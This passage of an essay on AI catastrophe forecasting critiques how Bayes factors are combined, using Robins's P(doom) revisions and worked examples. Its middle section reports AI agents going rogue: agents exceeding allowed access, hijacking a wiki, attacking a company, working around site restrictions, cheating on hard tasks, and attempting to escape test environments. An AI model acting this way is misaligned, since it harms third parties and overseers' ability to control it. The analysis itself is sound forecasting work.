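A year later, Robins (2026) called the earlier use of Bayes factors "completely wrong" in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. He dropped the factor for failed predictions because nobody could have observed a past extinction, and because most earlier alarms came from cranks and zealots rather than leading experts in the relevant field. He dropped the factor for developers and officials because competition can drive people to take a risk even when they believe it is real, and because officials may miss a danger or be afraid to mention it. These reasons had little to do with odds or overlap.

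He kept the superforecasters but treated them differently. In a 2026 survey, their median probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. Robins gave that number a weight of 60% and his own new starting probability, 42.22%, a weight of 40%:

$$0.6\times0.88\%+0.4\times42.22\%=17.42\%.$$

This is an average of two people's probabilities, not of Bayes factors. Robins describes the 60% weight as a reduction from the 80% he gave superforecasters the year before. That helps explain the original arithmetic, because multiplying a probability by 0.2 is the same as giving 80% of the weight to someone who puts the risk at zero. The 2025 calculation in effect blended opinions, though he called it Bayesian.

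The new method's result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how to average. Robins acknowledges that he could have used another weight or averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the log odds with the same weights gives 4.9% instead of 17.42%.

Most of the increase since 2025 came from the change of method, as he says. Applying the three old factors to the new 42.22% in the old way would have given 3.8%.

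The revised 17.42% is close to the 18.4% from averaging the reciprocals of the 2025 factors, but this is a coincidence. Robins had only one outside source left, so there were no factors to combine. A weight of 50% on the superforecasters would have given 21.6%, and a weight of 80% would have given 9.1%. Averaging the old reciprocals from the new starting point gives 21.5%. The near-match does not support averaging, and neither number can be checked because the true risk is unknown.

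Dropping the developers' factor was probably right, but in the 2025 debate Robins had planned to do it for a different reason. He said he would weaken the factor if insiders became worried. Under that rule, insiders' attitudes could lower the odds but never raise them, which is the earlier warning-sign mistake in reverse. Suppose insiders would seem calm in 80% of safe worlds and 48% of doomed ones, which gives the factor of 0.6. They would then seem alarmed in 20% of safe worlds and 52% of doomed ones, so seeing them alarmed should multiply the odds by 2.6. By August 2026, Robins thought developers and officials had begun to speak up. Using no factor is consistent only if insiders are about equally likely to seem calm in both kinds of world.

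### A stack that raises the risk

The same rules apply to evidence that points towards a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster starts at 5% and then makes six updates, each with a factor of 2. Two come from company reports of misbehaving AI agents, two from expert warnings and two from unexpected jumps in what AI can do.

| Treatment of the six updates | Combined factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all six | 64 | 77% |
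| Average within three pairs, multiply across them | 8 | 30% |
| Put reports and warnings in one group and the jumps in another | 4 | 17% |
| Average all six | 2 | 9.5% |

Multiplying across the three pairs is valid only if they are independent when no catastrophe is coming. That is doubtful, because experts often issue warnings after reading about the incidents. Merging the expert and incident pairs into one group allows for this dependence and lowers the result from 30% to 17%.

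One published update towards doom uses a rule much like the full average. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Zoellner starts from a prediction market's 13%, ignores the arguments he considers bad, and counts all the weak ones together as one bit of evidence, a factor of 2. He doesn't count them separately because he thinks most of them rephrase one argument, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things. Multiplying a factor of 2 for each of ten such arguments would raise 13% to 99%.

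Zoellner says that the extra bit raises the probability from 13% to 30%, but one bit doubles the odds, which gives 23%. Even 23% may be too high because, as with Robins's factor for developers, the starting probability may already include the evidence. Some people betting in the market may have already heard the arguments.

People who build automated forecasting systems face the same choice. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that multiplies one likelihood ratio per piece of evidence, assuming the pieces are independent given the outcome. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that such a product overweights dependent evidence, and shrinks it by raising the likelihoods to a power $\alpha$.

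For the six updates above, $\alpha=0.5$ turns 64 into 8, the same factor the three pairs gave. In the earlier model of equally correlated normal measurements, this correction would be exact if the correlation were 0.2. But a shrunken product of six e-values is valid under every kind of dependence only if $\alpha$ is at most 1/6, which gives the geometric mean or less. The forecasting paper selects $\alpha$ using a sample of questions, and no comparable sample exists for AI catastrophes.

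### Agent incidents as overlapping evidence

Real incidents are even harder to count than the invented ones. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers disclosures that brought OpenAI's total to 19 published cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Anthropic reported that month that its model Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions. In response, the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

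Someone who doubled the odds at each news story would be responding partly to the companies' publishing schedules. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a batch of six cases in September was the first under a new disclosure framework. The count is also incomplete. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, agents hijacked a German wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, but OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this because it was similar to incidents it had already shared. The similarity is a reasonable argument for giving the wiki incident little extra weight, but such omissions mean that outsiders can't use the published total to measure how often agents misbehave.

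Many of the incidents share causes. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* covers the two companies' reports on incidents from the summer. Both companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that gave the agents internet access, and on tasks so difficult that the agents resorted to cheating. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces Anthropic's July incidents to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

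A simple model shows how much shared causes matter. Suppose that incidents happen independently, and that over some period a world heading for catastrophe would produce 20 on average and a safe world 10. Each incident on its own doubles the odds, and multiplying nineteen factors of 2 gives 524,288. But that product leaves out the times when nothing happened, which favour the safe world. The Bayes factor for exactly 19 incidents is

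$$\Big(\frac{20}{10}\Big)^{19}e^{-(20-10)}\approx24.$$

Now suppose instead that each underlying fault causes about four incidents, so that the 19 come from five faults. A dangerous world would produce 5 faults on average and a safe one 2.5. If the number of incidents per fault is equally informative about both worlds, and so about neither, the Bayes factor is

$$2^5e^{-2.5}\approx2.6.$$

If the probability starts at 5%, the independent incidents would raise it to 56%, and the five faults would raise it to 12%. The rates are made up, but anyone who treats the incidents as evidence needs some view of what the rates are.

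If both worlds would produce the same number of incidents, the factor stays close to 1 however long the list gets. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes this point about convincing scientific results generated by AI. When such results are as easy to produce for false claims as for true ones, a large collection of them is no better than one. Similarly, any company that runs huge numbers of agents with live internet access might have incidents like these, whether or not a catastrophe is coming.

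Incidents could become more informative once the companies fix the common faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run. In a review of recent internal evaluations, the company found models using badly configured test environments, but none that broke out of its own sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems. If a model got past the new defences, a forgotten open connection would be a less likely explanation. By the chain rule, that incident could deserve a larger factor than the earlier ones.

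The incidents don't all move the estimate in one direction either. Robins halved the chance that intelligence brings moral goodness, from 30% to 15%, partly because capable AI systems had hacked into databases while admitting that this was wrong. But he raised the chance that people would stop a misaligned AI from 20% to 30%, because the incidents had made companies and governments pay attention. All his changes over the year, including those for faster AI progress, raised the starting probability from 37.5% to 42.22%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.22.

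*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a personal account by someone who found the arguments for AI risk convincing in 2022 but felt the danger only after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that good Bayesians who put a low probability on catastrophe shouldn't be able to predict that the next AI model will make them more worried. Someone who already expected agents to break out during tests should have included most of that worry in their earlier estimate. If they gave such an incident a 90% chance in a dangerous world and a 75% chance in a safe one, its Bayes factor for the dangerous world would be 1.2, however vivid the news was.

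### Is averaging a good rule for these lists?

The best reason to average is that double counting is common and hard to see in arguments about AI. Readers encounter the same few ideas in essays, podcasts, expert surveys and market prices, each of which looks like a separate source. Averaging limits the resulting error without requiring anyone to trace the repetition.

Averaging also discards the combined strength of evidence even when the updates really are independent. In the illustrative stack, a hundred more independent updates of factor 2 would still leave the forecaster at 9.5%, so a policymaker who had decided to act at 10% would never act.

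Averaging can understate reassuring evidence just as badly. *My AI vibes are shifting* lists considerations that took its author from 5% to 1%, and a reader asked how they added up to so large a change. The odds fell by a factor of 5.2. Multiplying ten independent considerations with a factor of 0.85 each would give about that reduction. Averaging would justify it only if at least one consideration cut the odds by a factor of 5.2 or more on its own.

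The equally weighted average also depends on how someone divides the list. Adding six irrelevant items with a factor of 1 to the illustrative stack lowers the average from 2 to 1.5, and the result from 9.5% to 7.3%. Anyone who wanted to play down the danger could do this without disputing any of the evidence. If Robins had listed developers and officials separately in 2025, each with a factor of 0.6, averaging the reciprocals would have given 19.9% instead of 18.4%. Fixing the list and its weights in advance prevents manipulation, but the choice of items is still somewhat arbitrary.

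Forecasters usually know something about how their evidence overlaps, such as which incidents had the same cause or which experts relied on the same survey. Grouping the overlapping updates therefore seems better than multiplying or averaging all of them.

For Robins's 2025 list, however, the choice of merging rule may matter less than whether the factors were right. Grouping the two kinds of expert gives 11.9%. If the failed predictions and the developers' calm are not evidence, as he later concluded, only the superforecasters' factor of 0.2 remains, which gives 10.7%. If superforecasters would have been almost as reassuring in a doomed world as in a safe one, that factor should be close to 1 too, and the estimate would stay near 37.5% under any of the rules.
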